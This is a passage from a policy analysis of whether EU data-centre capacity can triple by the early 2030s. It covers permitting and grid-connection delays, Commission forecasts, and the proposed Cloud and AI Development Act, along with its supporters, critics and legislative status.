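Most of the processors will be American, whoever rents them, as Stan pointed out when the call opened. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the consortia. EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening, but it only encourages bidders to add European chips in phase 2, if the bidders judge the chips good enough. A European-run site with American chips would still offer some independence, because a foreign cloud company could not switch it off or hand over its data. But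 it would be much more vulnerable to a halt in chip exports, because operators must replace their processors every few years to keep up.

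## Is data-centre capacity on course to triple, and would the new law help?

Data-centre capacity is growing, but probably too slowly to triple by April 2032, the later of the plan's two dates. The Commission's forecasts imply that EU capacity would triple around 2035 without the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and around 2033 with it. The Act is still being negotiated, and it would do more to speed up permits than to shorten the wait for a grid connection.

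### The starting point

The Commission supplied the missing baseline in June 2026, in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) for the Act, which gave the EU's expected data-centre capacity in 2025 as 12.4 GW. The figure comes from a study by the consultancy Technopolis and five other organisations. They added up the commercial sites in the online directory Data Center Map, others found through a survey, and the hyperscalers' publicly known sites. They left out private enterprise sites, which include most supercomputing facilities, so the AI factories hardly affect the total.

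The Commission estimates that 12.4 GW is almost 3 GW less than customers need. A shortage is harder to measure than capacity, but prices support the claim. The average asking price for a small (100-kilowatt) lease has risen by 51 per cent since 2022. Vacancy in Europe's main markets is at a record low of 7.4 per cent, although they still have some free space.

Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland account for 65 per cent of the EU data-centre market, mostly around Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin. Companies built there because of good network connections, nearby business customers and, in Ireland, low corporate tax. Getting electricity to a new site now takes longest in these same areas.

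### How fast would capacity have to grow?

Tripling capacity from 12.4 GW to 37.2 GW means adding 24.8 GW, which is 5.0 GW a year over five years or 3.5 GW a year over seven. The gigafactories would contribute little, since all seven together need only 0.93 GW to meet their phase 2 minimum.

The Commission cites a forecast that customers in Europe would take up a record 854 MW of new data-centre capacity in 2025. To triple its capacity, the EU would have to add four to six times that amount every year. The comparison is rough because the forecast includes the United Kingdom and measures the capacity customers take up rather than the capacity developers complete. It probably also excludes much of what the hyperscalers build for themselves.

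The deadline has become less clear since 2025. In June 2026 the Commission repeated "the next five-to-seven years" in its proposal for the Act, which taken literally delays the window by 14 months, to between June 2031 and June 2033. In the impact assessment, published the same day, it wrote that the EU should triple its "current" capacity by 2030. If "current" means 2026, the target has also risen, to about 42 GW at the growth rate the Commission expects.

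That rate is 12 per cent a year without the Act, well below the 17 per cent needed to triple capacity even in seven years. The table shows what the forecasts imply. The figures for 2036 come from the Technopolis study, and those for 2030 and 2032 assume steady growth from 2025.

| Gigawatts | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity without the Act | 22 | 27 | 42 |
| Capacity with the Act | 25 | 34 | 60 |
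| Demand | 29 | 37 | 61 |

On these figures, tripling capacity by 2032 would roughly match demand that year, so the target is not excessive. Without the Act, the EU would be 19 GW short in 2036. The study also found shortages of 12 GW with slower growth and 23 GW with faster growth.

Other figures in the impact assessment imply faster growth. The Commission estimates that each new gigawatt requires €3–4 billion of computing hardware, and that imports of chips and servers could total €47–83 billion between 2025 and 2030. That would be enough for roughly 16–21 GW of new capacity, bringing the total to 28–33 GW in 2030. The EU would still not triple its capacity by 2030, but it would be on course to do so by 2032. This faster growth is hard to reconcile with a rate of 12 per cent a year, and the Commission doesn't explain the difference.

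### What slows construction down?

A developer may need separate approvals for land use, construction, water, electricity and environmental impact, often from authorities that don't coordinate. Bulgaria's zoning rules have no suitable category for data centres. Delays led Apple to abandon a project in Ireland and held up a Google project in Luxembourg.

The length of the typical delay is less clear. The plan gave a figure of more than 48 months for permits alone, but the Commission's impact assessment put the average time for the whole process, from planning to opening, at 32 months. Both could be true if a minority of projects take much longer than the rest, but permits seem to delay the average project less than the plan suggested.

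Grid connections are a bigger obstacle in the established markets. The European Commission reports waits of three to five years in newer markets such as Italy and Spain, and seven to ten years in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. A developer who joined the queue in Frankfurt today could expect a connection between 2033 and 2036, after every version of the deadline. These waits are much longer than the 32-month average, which probably includes many projects that already had a connection or were timed from a later stage.

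Capacity that opens before 2032 will therefore have to come mainly from projects already in the queue, sites with an existing connection, and newer markets. Some developers are considering generating their own electricity. Using gas turbines would let them avoid the queue but would emit much more carbon dioxide.

Authorities have restricted data-centre construction in two of the four main hubs, Dublin and Amsterdam. Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and fear of overloading the grid led to a de facto moratorium on new applications in Dublin. The moratorium reportedly delayed €8–10 billion of investment. Municipalities around Amsterdam have imposed several moratoria, and the city itself imposed one in 2023.

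### What would the Act change?

National governments would carry out most of the measures in the Commission's proposal. Each government would appoint a facilitator to guide developers through every permit, from planning permission to the grid connection. It would also designate fast-track areas with suitable land, good network links and guaranteed electricity, now or in the future. In these areas, developers would receive all their permits within 18 months, except for environmental assessments, which a separate regulation is meant to speed up.

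Access to the fast-track areas would depend on a data centre's environmental performance, measured with a rating scheme under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. Governments could also subsidise especially innovative and efficient centres there, within EU limits on state aid. The choice of areas is meant to take account of local water supplies as well as the grid.

The Commission would also recognise "strategic projects", which could receive EU money. To qualify, a project would have to be unusually innovative and sustainable, or help spread capacity more evenly across the EU. The amount depends on the 2028–2034 budget.

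The package in the impact assessment also includes an EU-wide capacity target for 2035, in megawatts, with annual progress reports. The target and reports would be useful whatever happens to permits, because the EU has no official target figure and does not regularly count its capacity.

The Commission expects the facilitators to save six months per project and the fast-track areas another eight, cutting the average from 32 months to 18. It forecasts that this would raise 2036 capacity from 42 GW to 60 GW. If every project opened 14 months earlier, 2036 capacity would be about 48 GW, only a third of the forecast gain. The other 12 GW would have to come from projects that nobody would otherwise have built.

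Faster permits could plausibly lead to some extra projects by making data centres more profitable. The Commission estimates that the average annual return on a project would rise from 9.9 to 10.7 per cent. But it checked the assumed time savings with the industry, which stands to gain from the Act. The forecast also relies on other legislation, the European Grids Package, to make more electricity available. In Frankfurt or Dublin, getting a permit 14 months sooner is of little use to a developer who must wait seven years for power. I would therefore treat 60 GW as optimistic.

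The market would probably triple data-centre capacity without the Act, but later. Under the Commission's forecasts, the Act brings the tripling forward by about two years, or by about 14 months if it only speeds up existing projects. A tripling by the mid-2030s would therefore not show that the Act had worked.

The Act's other main purpose is to reduce public bodies' dependence on foreign cloud companies. Auditors would assess cloud services against four levels of sovereignty, all of which require infrastructure in the EU, and governments would decide which level each sensitive use needs. The Commission expects the top two levels, which only EU-controlled providers could meet, to cover about 10 per cent of public-sector demand. That would be worth about €4.5 billion in 2030, in a total market of €320 billion. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that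 the rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative, and the small share reserved for EU-controlled providers supports their argument.

### Who supports it, and who objects?

Data-centre operators are the new law's clearest supporters. Of the 30 who answered the relevant questions in the Commission's consultation, 97 per cent wanted faster approval for strategic projects and 83 per cent wanted a single office for permits. Several operators opposed letting the EU choose the fast-track areas, fearing it would add another layer of approval. The Commission accepted the argument and left the choice to national governments. But developers will therefore still face 27 national systems, which the Commission lists among the causes of slow construction.

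European cloud companies favour the audits and joint public purchasing, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). They hope audits will stop competitors from marketing services as "sovereign" without proof. Non-EU providers want the European market to stay open, including for public contracts. Marcelin reports that critics of the proposal, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The rules would exclude non-EU providers from some sensitive contracts, but they could still compete for most public contracts and sell freely to private customers.

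The hyperscalers would also benefit from faster construction. The Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65 per cent of European data-centre demand by 2028. They often reserve space before a building opens, leaving smaller European companies with what remains. Wade (2026) argues in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom* that the EU risks helping the companies it wants to depend on less. The impact assessment allows for fast-track areas reserved for centres of particular value to the EU, for example because of the customers they serve. Unless those areas make up a large part of the total, most of the new capacity will probably go to the hyperscalers.

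Environmental and community groups want less construction. In early November 2026, thousands of people marched in Dublin to demand a moratorium on large new data centres, and others protested in cities including Helsinki, Paris and Zaragoza, according to Wade. The Commission responds that the Act would favour efficient buildings. It expects emissions per gigawatt in 2036 to be about 8 per cent lower than without the Act.

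But data-centre capacity would also be much larger. Data centres used about 99 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly 3 per cent of EU generation. The Commission forecasts that they will use 314 terawatt-hours in 2036 without the Act and 408 with it. Total emissions between 2025 and 2036 would be about 16 per cent higher with the Act, so efficiency gains address only part of the objection. Water is a smaller concern across the EU because data centres account for about 0.04 per cent of the fresh water extracted, though a large site can strain supplies in a dry region.

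Opposition could also slow construction directly. In the United States, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to AI Policy Bulletin (2026). A proposal by Salvatore d'Ambrosio, published there, would amend the Act to give towns a say, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. These changes might lengthen some negotiations, but a long court case or a local moratorium could easily delay a developer by more than the 14 months the Act is supposed to save.

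### Where does the Act stand?

The Commission had promised a proposal by the end of March 2026 and adopted it on 3 June, about two months late. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave two negative opinions before a positive one, and this probably contributed to the delay. The published *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026) is dated 8 May, less than four weeks before the proposal was adopted.

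The European Parliament and the Council must now agree on a text. Parliament presented a report on the proposal in November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and Marcelin still classed the Act as legislation in progress on 18 November. The Commission assumes in its forecasts that the measures apply from 2027, which leaves little time for negotiation. Governments would then have to appoint facilitators and choose their fast-track areas. If developers could start using those areas in early 2028 and needed only the 18 months the Commission hopes for, the first data centres to benefit would open in mid-2029, less than a year before the plan's earlier deadline.
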